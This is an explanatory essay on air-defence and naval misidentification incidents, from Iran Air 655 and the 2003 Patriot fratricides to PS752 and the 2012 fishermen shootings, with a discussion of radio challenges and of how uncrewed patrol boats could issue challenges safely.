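The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains the findings of the American inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, and his superiors' comments. His timeline relies mainly on tapes from the ship's computers, and witnesses on a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, remembered the same climb and a similar transponder code. The evidence about what the airliner did is therefore strong, but what the ship's crew saw and heard is less certain because it depends on memory, and the public version of the report has many deletions.

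On the morning of 3 July the Vincennes and another frigate, the Elmer Montgomery, were fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Intelligence had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend, and Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners also used. The year before, an Iraqi jet had hit the US frigate Stark by mistake, and commanders had since told crews that they did not have to wait to be shot at.

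Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai at 06:47 UTC, 27 minutes late. The crew of the USS Vincennes had a list of commercial flights, and the identification supervisor checked it when the aircraft appeared.

| Time (UTC) | Recorded by the ship's computers | In the control room |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 nautical miles away, answering with civilian code 6760 | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
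| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, civilian code only | The identification supervisor reports a military code and a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship tells the task force commander that it will fire on an F-14 at 20 miles unless it turns away |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | The captain, Will Rogers, holds fire |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | An operator starts to report that the aircraft is descending |
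| 06:54 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | The ship fires two missiles, which hit the airliner at 13,500 feet |

The identification supervisor was using a separate device that showed code 1100 in a military mode, which the ship's intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. The code probably came from an aircraft other than the airliner. The device picked up IFF replies from a distance he set, and the setting did not follow the target. He set it when the airliner was over Bandar Abbas and left it unchanged for almost 90 seconds, while the airliner flew roughly seven miles. The device could therefore have picked up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground at the airfield. Such a signal would not normally reach a ship 47 miles away, but the weather that day was bending radio waves along the sea surface.

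The ship's main computer, which ties each reply to a track, never recorded a military code from the airliner. An operator queried the aircraft again and received only the civilian code. But someone had already tagged the track "F-14" on the large screen, and the tag was never removed.

The altitude reports are harder to explain. The readout of the operator who coordinated tactical information showed a steady climb, yet from about 15 miles out he repeatedly announced over the internal voice circuit that the aircraft was descending. Fogarty suggests that the operator may have confused the altitude on his readout with the range, or that he may have called out only the range and his listeners took it for altitude. As the range fell from 15 miles to 10, the airliner climbed from about 11,000 feet to 13,000, so anyone who mistook range for altitude would have thought it was descending.

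Navy medical officers also suggested that the operator, once convinced that the aircraft was an F-14 on an attack run, may have unconsciously fitted the data to that belief. They called this "scenario fulfillment". The two explanations are compatible, since a person who expects a descent is less likely to notice that he is reading the wrong number. Several of the crew later recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet, and the ship reported it to its superiors. But according to the tapes, the airliner was at that height 33 seconds after the first missile hit, when it was falling into the sea.

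Confusion over track numbers is a popular and plausible explanation for the Vincennes shootdown, but its role is a guess. The ship first tracked the airliner as number 4474, which later became 4131. At 06:52 an operator called up 4474 for five seconds and got a different aircraft, 110 miles away at 11,900 feet. Later writers have suggested that this second aircraft was a US Navy jet descending to land, and that somebody asked about 4474 and reported the jet's descent as the airliner's. However, Fogarty's team found no sign that two aircraft had shared a number on the data link, and did not connect the old number with the altitude reports.

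The warnings could not have established whether the aircraft was civilian. The Vincennes sent five on a military distress frequency that airliners do not use, and four on the civilian distress frequency, which Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy to monitor. The ship also pointed a fire-control radar at the aircraft, which would have set off an alarm in a fighter, but airliners have no equipment to detect it.

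Several people could have stopped the engagement:

- **The air-warfare officer.** Rogers was concentrating on the gunboats and relied on this officer's advice. The officer could have checked the altitude on the readout in front of him, but he passed on the descent as fact because he trusted the men reporting it.
- **The captain.** When another officer stood up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial airliner, Rogers raised his hand in acknowledgement and the process carried on.
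- **The crew of the Sides.** Two of them identified the aircraft as a regular pilgrim flight, and their captain judged that it was no threat. Nothing in the public timeline indicates that this reached the Vincennes.
- **The task force commander.** He approved the engagement, on condition that the ship warned the aircraft first. He had no live data link, so he was approving the ship's description of the aircraft.

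The crew's experience may also have misled them. In the month before the shootdown, US ships in the area issued 150 challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and two to airliners, so crews had good reason to expect that an aircraft they were challenging was military. But more than 1,700 commercial flights passed through a single control region in one week that July, and crews had not needed to challenge most of them. An airliner that was late, low and heading for the ship was one of the few they did challenge.

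Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought it "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was probably not decisive, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. Crist sent the air-warfare officer a letter of censure, but the secretary of defence ordered it withdrawn on Crowe's recommendation.

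Crowe himself had given the first public account, saying that the aircraft was diving and outside its air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* contrasted this with Fogarty's findings that it was climbing and inside the corridor. In 1992 Crowe also acknowledged that the Vincennes had been in Iranian territorial waters, although its crew had said in warnings to the aircraft that the ship was in international waters. First official accounts of a shootdown usually come from the people who have just made the mistake, so they deserve little weight until somebody has examined the recordings.

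### The 2003 Patriot shootdowns

Late on 22 March 2003, a few days into the invasion of Iraq, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning to their base in Kuwait. The second had just begun its descent when an American Patriot missile hit it at 17,938 feet and killed both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which had the US Army's cooperation.

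The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their computer also checked for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, by comparing each contact's flight profile with stored criteria. The Tornado's descent matched the criteria. The computer sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal and received no reply, which met the last condition for classifying the contact as a missile. The crew's display marked it with the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, heading straight at them, and they had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

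The radar had detected a real aircraft, but the software had misclassified it as an anti-radiation missile. The software's criteria were very broad because they were based on many such missiles from around the world. The inquiry thought they should have covered only the missiles that Iraq was known to have. With narrower criteria, a crew might miss a missile that intelligence did not know about, and could die as a result. But Iraq had been under an arms embargo for more than twelve years, so an unknown missile was a smaller danger than misclassifying one of the hundreds of friendly aircraft descending into Kuwait.

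The Tornado's IFF set had passed its check before takeoff. The inquiry concluded that the set later developed a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The crew could follow the procedure for returning without IFF only if they knew that their set had failed.

The battery could send the encrypted IFF question, known as Mode 4, but had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, a simpler question that all coalition aircraft could answer. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributory factor. They may have made no difference, because if a power failure had disabled the Tornado's whole IFF set, the aircraft would not have answered a Mode 1 question either.

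Information from outside the battery would have been a better safeguard. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach their headquarters only by a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, which here means that the crew had no direct link to headquarters, though people still decided to launch. With a wider picture of the air traffic, the crew might have recognised a friendly jet that was following the published height and speed for a return to base. The officials who wrote those return procedures could also have helped by taking account of where the Patriot batteries were.

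The crew's training made a correction less likely. The army had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they had practised recognising generic threats but not identifying false alarms. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The Register (2004) quotes a harsher description of "inexperienced US troops, heavily reliant on technology", but the inquiry considered the crew fully trained, which is more worrying because it means they did roughly what the army had prepared them to do.

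Eleven days later, on 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, as he was returning in his F/A-18 to the carrier Kitty Hawk. According to *Army of None* (2018), by the former Pentagon official Paul Scharre, the battery had been keeping its launchers on standby as a precaution, which prevented the software from firing. A false track then appeared that looked like an incoming ballistic missile. Headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending the crew to prepare. But the software was still in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. While searching for the ballistic missile, the Patriot missiles detected White's jet and hit it.

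If Scharre is right, nobody decided to fire that night. People believed they had kept the final decision for themselves, but only a switch was stopping the system from firing, and the person who ordered it thrown did not realise what it would do. A supervisor who is properly sceptical of the computer's labels can still lose control of it by misunderstanding its settings.

In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. It found that the operating procedures were largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software, an approach suited to heavy missile attacks. But Iraq fired few missiles, of which Patriot engaged nine, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly flights passing so many batteries, even a very unlikely error was likely to happen somewhere. The task force wanted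 operators to have more control, which it said would require changes to software, displays and training.

### Ukraine International 752

In the early hours of 8 January 2020, Iran fired missiles at US positions in Iraq and put its air defences on alert for American retaliation. Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, a Boeing 737, was waiting to leave Tehran for Kyiv. A Tor-M1, a vehicle that carries its own radar and short-range missiles, was stationed near the airport.

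Iran and Canada have published conflicting reports on the shootdown. Iran's Civil Aviation Organization's *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020) set out the facts as Iran saw them, and a final report followed in March 2021. The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) draws on classified intelligence as well as public sources. Neither government is neutral, since Iran's forces fired the missiles and 55 of the dead were Canadian citizens. But both governments accept that the launcher was probably misaligned and that the operator mistook the airliner for a threat, so these points are fairly reliable.

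The sequence, in Tehran time, went roughly as follows:

1. At about 04:00 Iran raised its alert level, and the military took over the job of approving departures, according to World of Aviation.
2. At 04:54 the launcher moved 100 metres. The crew did not realign its direction system with north afterwards, according to Iran.
3. At 06:07 the launcher came off standby, and three minutes later the military cleared Flight 752 to leave.
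4. At 06:11 the airliner began its take-off run, which FlightGlobal puts about four minutes after the change in the launcher's status.
5. The operator detected the aircraft and, within 30 seconds, sent a message to his coordination centre that never arrived, according to Iran's account as reported by Janes, a defence publisher.
6. Shortly before 06:15, with no reply from the centre, he fired the first of two missiles.

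Iran's first report gave the misalignment as 107 degrees, while Canada uses a figure of 105. The airliner was flying north-west, away from the airport, on a heading of 309 degrees. On the launcher's display it appeared to be on a heading of 56 degrees, coming from the south-west, the direction of Iraq. An error of 105 degrees also shifts an aircraft's displayed position, so that one 10 kilometres from the launcher appears almost 16 kilometres from where it really is.

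An error that large should have been easy to notice. Four other airliners had left immediately before Flight 752, and they too would have appeared in the wrong part of the sky. Iran says the launcher was on standby until 06:07. *Command and Control Failures*, a chapter of the Canadian report, calls this claim unsubstantiated but concedes that if standby meant switching off the radar, the crew would have had less chance to spot the error. If the radar was off until then, Flight 752 would have passed the launcher undetected had it not been running late.

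Iran's explanation for the missing approval is weaker. Iran has offered no proof that the link to the coordination centre failed, and a general failure should have affected other launchers too. The centre may instead have been overloaded. Either way, the operator apparently had no authority to fire. The Canadian team knew of nothing that contradicted Iran's claim that he lacked approval, and thought it very unlikely that his orders allowed him to launch without it, even on high alert.

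The first missile exploded close to the aircraft and damaged it. The second exploded 12 seconds later and probably "did not affect" the aircraft, according to Iran International's *Ukrainian Flight Shot Down As Misidentified Target, Iran Final Report Claims*. The Canadian team thought the operator fired again after seeing that the first missile had not destroyed the target. He therefore seems to have had a moment to look at the contact again, but he used it to check for a hit rather than to identify the aircraft.

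The coordination centre had the airliner's flight plan and was receiving the civilian radar picture, information that would have saved the aircraft. The aircraft's transponder was also working normally. The launcher's commanders could have compared the launcher's track with the civilian one and seen the mismatch, and Canada thinks they should have caught such a large error. Canada's report puts most of the blame on senior officials, who could have closed the airspace, on the grounds that the operator would never have encountered the airliner if they had planned properly.

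Iran's final report did little to answer this. It gave two paragraphs to causes and contributing factors, according to an AFP story carried by SpaceWar, and its investigators considered the military's conduct outside their scope. Canada dismissed the report as having "no hard facts or evidence". That criticism is fair on the questions that matter most for preventing a repeat, such as how Iran trained the operator and why nobody above him intervened. It is too harsh on the misalignment, which Canada's own experts later found consistent with the launcher's technical specifications.

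### Friendly jets over the Red Sea and Kuwait

Crews still shoot down friendly aircraft, even though IFF should make those aircraft the easiest to spare. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles within about a minute at two Super Hornets from the carrier Harry S. Truman, which was running flight operations. One missile hit its target, whose two aviators ejected, and the other missed. According to *Five minutes of chaos*, the investigation found that the cruiser had also targeted a third Super Hornet but had not fired on it.

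The investigation concluded that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team in the control room could not help him regain it. The team showed poor judgement, but it also had poor information, because the strike group's IFF equipment and data link had been failing for weeks. A crew that knows its IFF is unreliable has all the more reason to distrust a missing reply, so the equipment was not solely to blame. The Vincennes investigators had described a similar situation 36 years earlier, in which the captain relied on a summary that his subordinates had not checked.

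The loss of three American F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026 is less well documented. The US military attributes it to friendly fire, but only unnamed officials have blamed a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot. If one pilot did shoot down all three, the first loss did not make him or his controllers stop, much as the operator near Tehran fired again after his first missile. Any explanation should stay provisional until investigators publish the recordings.

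### Drone watches in Denmark and Russia

Since 2025, soldiers far from any front line have been watching the sky for drones, which are small, slow and often silent on the radio. This creates a different kind of mistake, because the observer may be a sentry with a rifle and no radar, and may see only a light in the dark.

In September 2025, while Denmark was on edge over drone sightings at its airports and bases, Danish soldiers fired 43 shots at Borris, a military training area in Jutland. The army's revised report of October 2026 confirms the shooting, but not that the soldiers were aiming at an airliner. According to the report, a passenger aircraft may have been passing at the time. Small arms cannot reach an airliner at cruising height, so the danger depends on how low the aircraft was. A distant aircraft flying towards an observer with its landing lights on can seem to hover, as a sentry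 would expect a drone to do. The soldiers might have identified what they saw more reliably with a flight-tracking app on a mobile phone than by eye.

In March 2026 a light aircraft was reportedly shot down near Kolomna, a town south-east of Moscow. This report is much less reliable than the one from Borris, and too weak to count as an established case. It is still believable because Ukraine has converted light aircraft into long-range attack drones, which could appear on radar with the same size, speed and height as piloted ones. Many light aircraft also fly without a published schedule, so an air-defence crew has less to check them against than for an airliner.

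### Whether a machine would have done better

After the Vincennes incident, it was natural to think that the computer should have made the decision. Pentagon sources took a similar line in Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*, saying that overwrought sailors had misread good radar data. Fogarty wrote that if Rogers had relied only on information from his combat system, he "might not have engaged".

On the available data, the argument is strong. Software that read the track file directly would not have had the false reports of a military code and a descent towards the ship. Suppose the crew were 90% sure the aircraft was hostile, which is odds of 9 to 1. Suppose also that a fighter is 50 times as likely as an airliner to send a military code and 10 times as likely to descend towards the ship, and that the two signs are independent. Without the two reports, the odds fall by a factor of 500, to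 9 to 500, or a probability of about 2%. These numbers are invented, but the false reports could easily have accounted for most of the crew's confidence.

However, even with correct data, the decision to fire depends on a rule. Crowe thought that without the F-14 report the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and that Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. A computer programmed with that policy could have destroyed Flight 655 even if it had the correct altitude and transponder code. It might also have fired earlier. The ship had announced that it would engage at 20 miles, and a computer programmed with that rule would have done so. Rogers waited until about 10 miles because nobody had detected a fighter's radar. His hesitation gave the crew extra time, but they wasted it.

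In the Patriot cases, by contrast, the software made the first mistake. The crew's approval over Kuwait was a weak safeguard, because they had the same information as the computer, had only a minute to use it, and had been trained to agree with it. The army had taught them this over-reliance on automation, which is often described as a weakness in operators. The army had reasons to do so, since an operator who doubts every alarm will sooner or later respond too slowly to a real missile.

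A different program might have saved the Tornado by requiring a contact to meet the criteria for another ten seconds before classifying it as a missile. In that time, the jet's flight path would probably have changed enough to rule it out. However, a missile flying at 600 metres a second would have come 6 kilometres closer during the delay. The army could have decided whether that was acceptable before the war, which would have been much better than deciding in the last minute before impact.

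Near Tehran, a machine relying on the launcher's radar would have been no better than the operator at recognising the airliner, because the radar was misaligned. But software could have compared the launcher's tracks with civilian radar and raised an alarm when every aircraft appeared in the wrong place. A lock could also have prevented any launch without the coordination centre's approval. On Iran's own account, this would have saved all 176 people, even with the radar misaligned and the operator convinced that he was under attack. Commanders are reluctant to install such a lock because it would also disarm the launcher whenever an enemy jammed its radio.

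We cannot tell from these cases whether people or machines make fewer mistakes overall. Investigators study shootdowns, not the far larger number of encounters in which a crew recognised an airliner and let it pass, or a computer corrected a label before anyone acted on it. A fair comparison would need the errors of both people and machines across the same encounters, including the uneventful ones. The Vincennes case is therefore not enough to argue for automation, nor are the Patriot cases enough to argue against it.

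The cases do support a narrower use of machines, checking what people say against what the sensors have recorded. On the Vincennes, officers had to look away from the large screens to a small readout to see the airliner's altitude, and most of them listened to a colleague instead. Crowe recommended that the navy look into displaying "ascending" or "descending" beside a contact on the large screens. In July 1988, that display would have shown the captain the word "ascending" while a man was shouting that the aircraft was coming down.

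## Radio challenges, interception and warning shots

If sensors and flight lists don't identify a contact, the crew can radio it to ask what it is or order it to turn away. This works only if the people on the other craft notice the challenge, realise it is meant for them, understand it, and have time to obey. In 1988, the pilot of Iran Air Flight 655 probably didn't notice the warnings because he was too busy to listen to the emergency frequency.

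### How a challenge works in the air

Military and civilian crews can normally reach each other on 121.5 MHz, the civilian emergency frequency. ICAO's *Manual concerning Interception of Civil Aircraft* (1990) requires crews on long flights over water to monitor it continuously, except when they are talking on another channel or other cockpit duties prevent it. Crews on most other flights only have to monitor it as far as they can.

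A caller who can read the aircraft's flight number from ADS-B should use it. Otherwise, the caller has to describe the aircraft by its position, height and heading, preferably in terms of airports and airways, since the pilots do not know where the ship is. ICAO's *Rules of the Air* (2024) gives "INTERCEPTED AIRCRAFT" as the standard form of address during an interception. That is clear enough if the pilots can see a fighter beside them, but if a ship below the horizon used it, every crew on the frequency would have to guess which aircraft was meant.

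ICAO wants states to intercept civil aircraft only as a last resort. The recommended procedure is roughly this:

1. The fighter approaches from behind and takes up a position to the left, slightly above and ahead, where the captain can see it. At first it stays at least 300 metres away.
2. It moves in gently until its pilot can identify the aircraft. If that is all the military wanted to know, it leaves in a shallow dive.
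3. If the airliner has to change course, the fighter rocks its wings and flashes its navigation lights, which means "follow me". The airliner does the same to acknowledge, and follows the fighter through a slow turn.
4. To release the airliner, the fighter breaks away in an abrupt climbing turn. To make it land, the fighter lowers its wheels and flies over the runway.

The airliner's crew must obey the fighter pilot, tell air traffic control if possible, call on 121.5 MHz, and normally set the transponder to the emergency code 7700. If the two crews share no language, they use set English phrases, each transmitted twice. The fighter pilot can use five, including "FOLLOW" and "YOU LAND". The airliner's crew can answer "WILCO" (will comply), "CAN NOT" or "AM LOST", among others.

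Airliner pilots can take longer to notice a fighter than a crew under threat might expect. According to ICAO's manual, they may need several minutes even in daylight and clear weather, with the fighter within their field of view. At 450 knots, an airliner covers more than 22 nautical miles in three minutes.

An interception can also trigger a collision-avoidance alert for the airliner's pilots to climb or descend, and the fighter pilot could mistake that manoeuvre for evasion. ICAO therefore asks fighters to stop transmitting their altitude within 20 nautical miles of the airliner. It also strongly discourages firing tracer (rounds that glow in flight) to attract attention, because it endangers the people on board.

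### Korean Air Lines 007

On the night of 31 August 1983 (UTC), a Korean Air Lines Boeing 747 strayed into Soviet airspace on its way to Seoul. ICAO's *Summary of Findings and Conclusions*, from an investigation completed a decade later, found no evidence that the crew knew they were off course, although they had been for more than five hours. Soviet fighters tried and failed to intercept the aircraft over Kamchatka. More than an hour later, another fighter caught up with it near Sakhalin Island.

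The fighter pilot reported flashing his lights at 18:19 and firing a burst from his cannon at 18:21. ICAO found nothing on the cockpit voice recorder to suggest that the airliner's crew noticed either. Investigators could not establish where the fighter was at the time, so it may have been behind the airliner, where the crew could not have seen it. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *More Facts on Flight 007*, the cannon fired no tracer, so the shells would have been almost impossible to see in the dark. ICAO also found that nobody on the Soviet side called the airliner on 121.5 MHz or any other radio frequency.

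Shortly after 18:20 the airliner began a routine climb from 33,000 to 35,000 feet, which controllers in Tokyo had just approved. Soviet commanders thought they had already challenged the aircraft, so they took the climb for evasion. It seemed to confirm their assumption that the aircraft was an American RC-135 reconnaissance plane. A few minutes later the fighter shot the airliner down, killing all 269 people on board.

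Visual identification could have saved the airliner. The Christian Science Monitor reported that its navigation lights were on, although the fighter pilot had been told to expect a darkened spy plane. The pilot, Gennadi Osipovich, said in interviews years later that he had seen two rows of windows and recognised the aircraft as a civilian type, but had not told his controllers because they did not ask. If his memory is right, the military decided to shoot down the airliner without finding out what he had seen.

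### How a challenge works at sea

Ships use channel 16 on marine VHF radio for distress calls and first contact. Large merchant ships have to monitor it. A small fishing boat may have no radio, or its radio may be tuned to the channel other fishermen are using.

If the other ship is broadcasting on AIS, the caller can address it by name. The caller can also send a digital call that sounds an alarm only on that ship's radio, which is more reliable than a voice call that the crew may not be listening for. A boat without AIS is harder to address. The caller can give the boat's position, course and speed, but a fisherman without a chart display can't easily check whether they match his own.

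Crews can use searchlights, loudhailers, sirens and flares to signal boats that do not answer the radio. In the International Code of Signals, "stop your vessel instantly" is one short, one long and two short flashes or blasts. Under the collision rules, five short blasts mean that the sender doubts the other vessel is doing enough to avoid a collision. A merchant officer should know both signals, but someone fishing from an open boat may not know either and may not hear them over the engine.

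Warning shots come last, and the rules of engagement determine who may order them. They make more sense at sea than in the air, because a burst fired into the water ahead of a boat makes a splash that its crew may see. But the splash can go unnoticed in choppy water, and bullets can ricochet off the surface. In the *M/V Saiga* case of 1999, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea described the normal practice for stopping a ship. The pursuer first signals by sound or light, may fire across the bows if that fails, and may use force against the ship only as a last resort.

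### Two shootings of fishermen in 2012

On 15 February 2012, Italian marines were guarding the tanker Enrica Lexie against pirates about 20 nautical miles off Kerala, in southern India. They shot and killed two fishermen, Valentine Jelastine and Ajeesh Pink, on an Indian boat, the St Antony. The marines believed the boat was attacking and said they had flashed lights, shown their weapons and fired warning shots into the water. The boat's captain said that most of his 11-man crew had been asleep and that the shooting came without warning.

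The case turned into a long dispute over who could try the marines. In 2020 an arbitral tribunal held that they had immunity from Indian prosecution, but that Italy had breached India's freedom of navigation and owed compensation. Italy paid, and a judge in Rome closed the criminal case in 2022.

In July 2012, a security team on the USNS Rappahannock, a US Navy refuelling ship, fired a heavy machine gun at a small boat near Dubai, killing one Indian fisherman and wounding three others. The navy said the boat had approached rapidly and ignored repeated warnings. Survivors said they had received no warning, and one told reporters that they had been speeding up to go around the ship.

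In both cases, the two sides could be telling the truth. A guard who flashes a light believes he has given a warning, even if nobody on the boat is awake to see it. Speeding up to pass a large ship is ordinary behaviour for a small boat, but from the ship's deck it looks like the start of an attack. The navy had good reason to fear such an attack, since bombers in a small boat packed with explosives had killed 17 sailors on the USS Cole in 2000.

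The guards could not tell how many of their warnings the fishermen had received. A second attempt should use a different method, because more flashes won't help if nobody on the boat can see the light.

### Why silence is weak evidence

Radio silence was the weakest of the three signs in the earlier Bayes example, and ICAO's 1990 manual says that an aircraft that fails to comply with an interceptor's instructions does not necessarily have unfriendly intentions. It may have an emergency or too little fuel to reach the airfield. Its crew may not understand the signals or the language or, in rare cases, may be confused by a lack of oxygen. If an aircraft does not respond, the manual tells the fighter pilot to keep watching it until it lands or leaves the closed airspace, and then to file a report.

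The rules also require some silent aircraft to keep going. Under the Rules of the Air, an airliner that loses its radio in cloud normally holds its last assigned speed and height for seven minutes if controllers are using radar. It then follows its flight plan. To a warship on its route, an airliner following this rule would seem to ignore every call, keep approaching, and then change height without explanation.

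In October 2026 a Corendon Airlines Boeing 737 flying from Corfu to Nuremberg sent transponder code 7500, which signals a hijacking. A Croatian Rafale fighter intercepted the airliner, and the fighter's pilot identified it by eye and escorted it out of Croatian airspace, according to tportal's *Putnički zrakoplov koji je na noge digao i NATO, nije bio jedini*. Other countries then escorted it until it landed. The 177 passengers and six crew were unharmed, and German police found no sign of danger. Croatia's defence minister said that the main and backup radios had both failed and that somebody had probably selected the hijack code by mistake. This explanation is provisional because the inquiry was still open at the time.

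The radio-failure code, 7600, differs by one digit from the hijack code, 7500. Under the 1990 manual, a controller who sees 7500 asks the pilot to confirm it, and takes silence to mean that the pilot selected it deliberately. Hijackers may be preventing the pilot from speaking, but a pilot whose radio has failed cannot answer either. The check therefore fails when a pilot is most likely to enter 7500 by mistake, while trying to enter 7600.

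The fighter pilot could see that the aircraft was an airliner, but he could not rule out a hijacking, because a hijacked Boeing looks like any other from outside. The escorts could watch the aircraft all the way to Nuremberg, which protected the passengers because nobody had to decide in the air whether it had been hijacked.

Lithuania's chief of defence, Raimundas Vaikšnoras, said in November 2026 that forces had been nearly ready to fire at an object that spring before they identified it as an ultralight, a very small piloted aircraft. Daily Baltic's *Vaikšnoras says fighter nearly fired at an ultralight aircraft* (2026) relays his account from a radio interview but gives no details of how close they came or what made them look again. Vaikšnoras said that peacetime rules require visual identification before anyone destroys a target, because it could be an ultralight, a paraglider or a person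 in a balloon. A radio challenge would be a poor substitute for visual identification, since some of these people have no radio.

Visual identification takes time and does not guarantee that a fighter can then stop a real threat. On the night of 11 November, NATO jets identified a drone that had entered Lithuania from Belarus but could not shoot it down. In peacetime, with only the occasional stray drone, it is usually acceptable to risk letting one through to avoid killing a paraglider. That risk would be harder to accept during a raid by a hundred armed drones, which is a good reason to clear light aircraft from the sky before a raid starts.

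### What a machine challenger must do

An uncrewed patrol boat that hails other vessels on its own would have to do several things that a good human watchkeeper does without much thought.

An autonomous system must address its radio challenges to the right craft. Before using a ship's name from AIS, the software should check that the broadcast position matches a radar contact, and ideally that the camera shows a ship of the right type. For a boat without AIS, a description such as "white fishing boat, one mile east of the oil terminal" is better than coordinates, because the people on board can check it by looking around. If the wrong ship starts to turn, the system must detect this and cancel the order. Otherwise, the order may create a collision risk with a vessel that was never of interest.

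A radio challenge should be short and in plain language. It needs to identify the caller and the vessel being called, and give one instruction, such as "turn south now". A long statement of the caller's legal rights can come later. In the Gulf, a machine might need to broadcast in Arabic, Farsi, Hindi, Malayalam and Tamil as well as English. Machines have an advantage over most human crews because they can store a tested recording in each language.

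Recognising an answer is harder. A fisherman may reply in dialect on a noisy channel, wave, hold up his nets or cut his engine. The machine should count any action that removes the danger as compliance, even if it asked for something else. For example, if it orders a boat to turn south and the boat stops instead, it should treat the boat as having complied.

ICAO's interception signals are a useful precedent for handling ambiguous answers. An intercepted aircraft switches all its lights on and off regularly to show that it cannot comply, and flashes them irregularly to show that it is in distress. A fighter pilot could easily confuse the two at night. But the pilot is supposed to respond to both by breaking away and letting the aircraft proceed, so the confusion does no harm. Designers of an autonomous system should likewise assign the same safe response to the answers it is most likely to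 confuse.

The machine must also hand over to a person when it gets no answer or one it cannot interpret. That person needs the camera picture, the audio of any reply and a record of the calls so far. A screen that reads "three warnings ignored" would repeat the mistake of the guards in 2012, because the machine has evidence only that it sent three warnings.

Finally, an uncrewed patrol boat must be able to end a challenge. A fighter pilot can release an intercepted aircraft by saying "PROCEED". The boat needs an equivalent, or a tanker that has stopped as instructed may keep waiting for permission to move. The boat should also stop challenging after a fixed number of calls, or if it loses its link to the person in charge. It can then back away, which is easier for it than for a crewed boat because it has no one aboard to protect.

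### A time budget

A small boat is three nautical miles from an uncrewed patrol boat and heading straight for it at 25 knots. The patrol boat is guarding an anchored tanker. The person supervising the patrol boat has to decide what to do by the time the small boat is half a nautical mile away, which gives them six minutes. The steps below are illustrative.

| Time (min:sec) | Distance (nautical miles) | Next step |
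|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | 3.0 | The software checks AIS, radar and camera |
| 1:00 | 2.6 | First radio call, in two languages |
| 1:30 | 2.4 | The machine listens and watches for 45 seconds |
| 2:15 | 2.1 | Second call, with siren and searchlight |
| 2:45 | 1.9 | The machine listens and watches for a minute |
| 3:45 | 1.4 | A person takes over, with two minutes to look, speak and decide |
| 5:45 | 0.6 | 15 seconds in reserve |
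| 6:00 | 0.5 | Decision point |

The schedule only just works. At 40 knots, the small boat would reach the decision point after 3 minutes 45 seconds, just as the machine was due to hand over. The same thing would happen at 25 knots if the radar first detected a low wooden hull at two miles, because the whole encounter would then last 3 minutes 36 seconds.

A better design alerts the person at the first call and lets the machine continue while they assess the situation. They would then have five minutes if the approaching boat is travelling at 25 knots, and 2 minutes 45 seconds at 40 knots. But this design would interrupt the person more often, usually for boats that will turn away by themselves, and someone supervising ten patrol boats might start to ignore the alerts.

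Warnings to large ships have to allow for the distance they need to turn or stop. Under the International Maritime Organization's 2002 manoeuvring standards, a ship making its tightest turn should travel no more than 4.5 times its own length before it has turned 90 degrees. An emergency stop can take 15 lengths, or more for the largest ships. For a 330-metre tanker, 4.5 lengths is about 0.8 nautical miles and 15 lengths is about 2.7.

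If the tanker is doing 15 knots and its officers take three minutes to hear the call, check for other traffic and give the order, it travels another 0.75 miles before it begins to respond. To keep it half a mile away, the challenger must call at about two miles if the tanker is to turn, or about four if it is to stop. A loaded tanker barely changes direction in the first moments of a turn, so software that allowed only 45 seconds after the call would record a refusal even if the captain was complying.

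### Whether uncrewed craft should challenge civilians at all

The best argument for using uncrewed boats to challenge vessels is that they can do it miles from the ship they protect, which gives a confused fisherman more time to respond and keeps a real attacker further away. With no crew on board to protect, an uncrewed boat can also wait longer before firing than the guards on the Rappahannock did. It can record its radio exchanges and camera footage, which would have helped settle both disputes of 2012.

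Designers may not use the extra time to be patient, though. In a US Navy demonstration in 2014, five uncrewed boats converged on a target by themselves, and the navy said that a human would have to approve any shot. The chief of naval research said that if a vessel came closer, "we can give them another warning", or say that it had come too close and would now be destroyed. He gave the vessel's closeness as the reason to fire, even though distance should be an advantage of using uncrewed boats. Vice reported that the navy's lawyers were still working out the rules of engagement.

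A challenge from an uncrewed boat is also likely to confuse people. A fisherman who has never seen such a boat may not know who owns it, whether anyone can hear him, or whether it is armed. Some fishermen will ignore the challenge, while others may come closer to look, or cut their nets loose and flee, which costs them money. In peacetime on the high seas, a navy has no general right to order foreign ships out of its way, so many of these orders would be requests. Repeating them every day in the same fishing grounds amounts to harassment.

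These problems get worse as the number of machines grows. If five boats each broadcast a 20-second message once a minute, they need 100 seconds of airtime per minute on a channel that ships also use to call for help. A fisherman with a broken radio will answer none of the five boats, and the software should not count this as five refusals. A group of machines should therefore send each challenge only once, as a group, and keep a single shared record of it.

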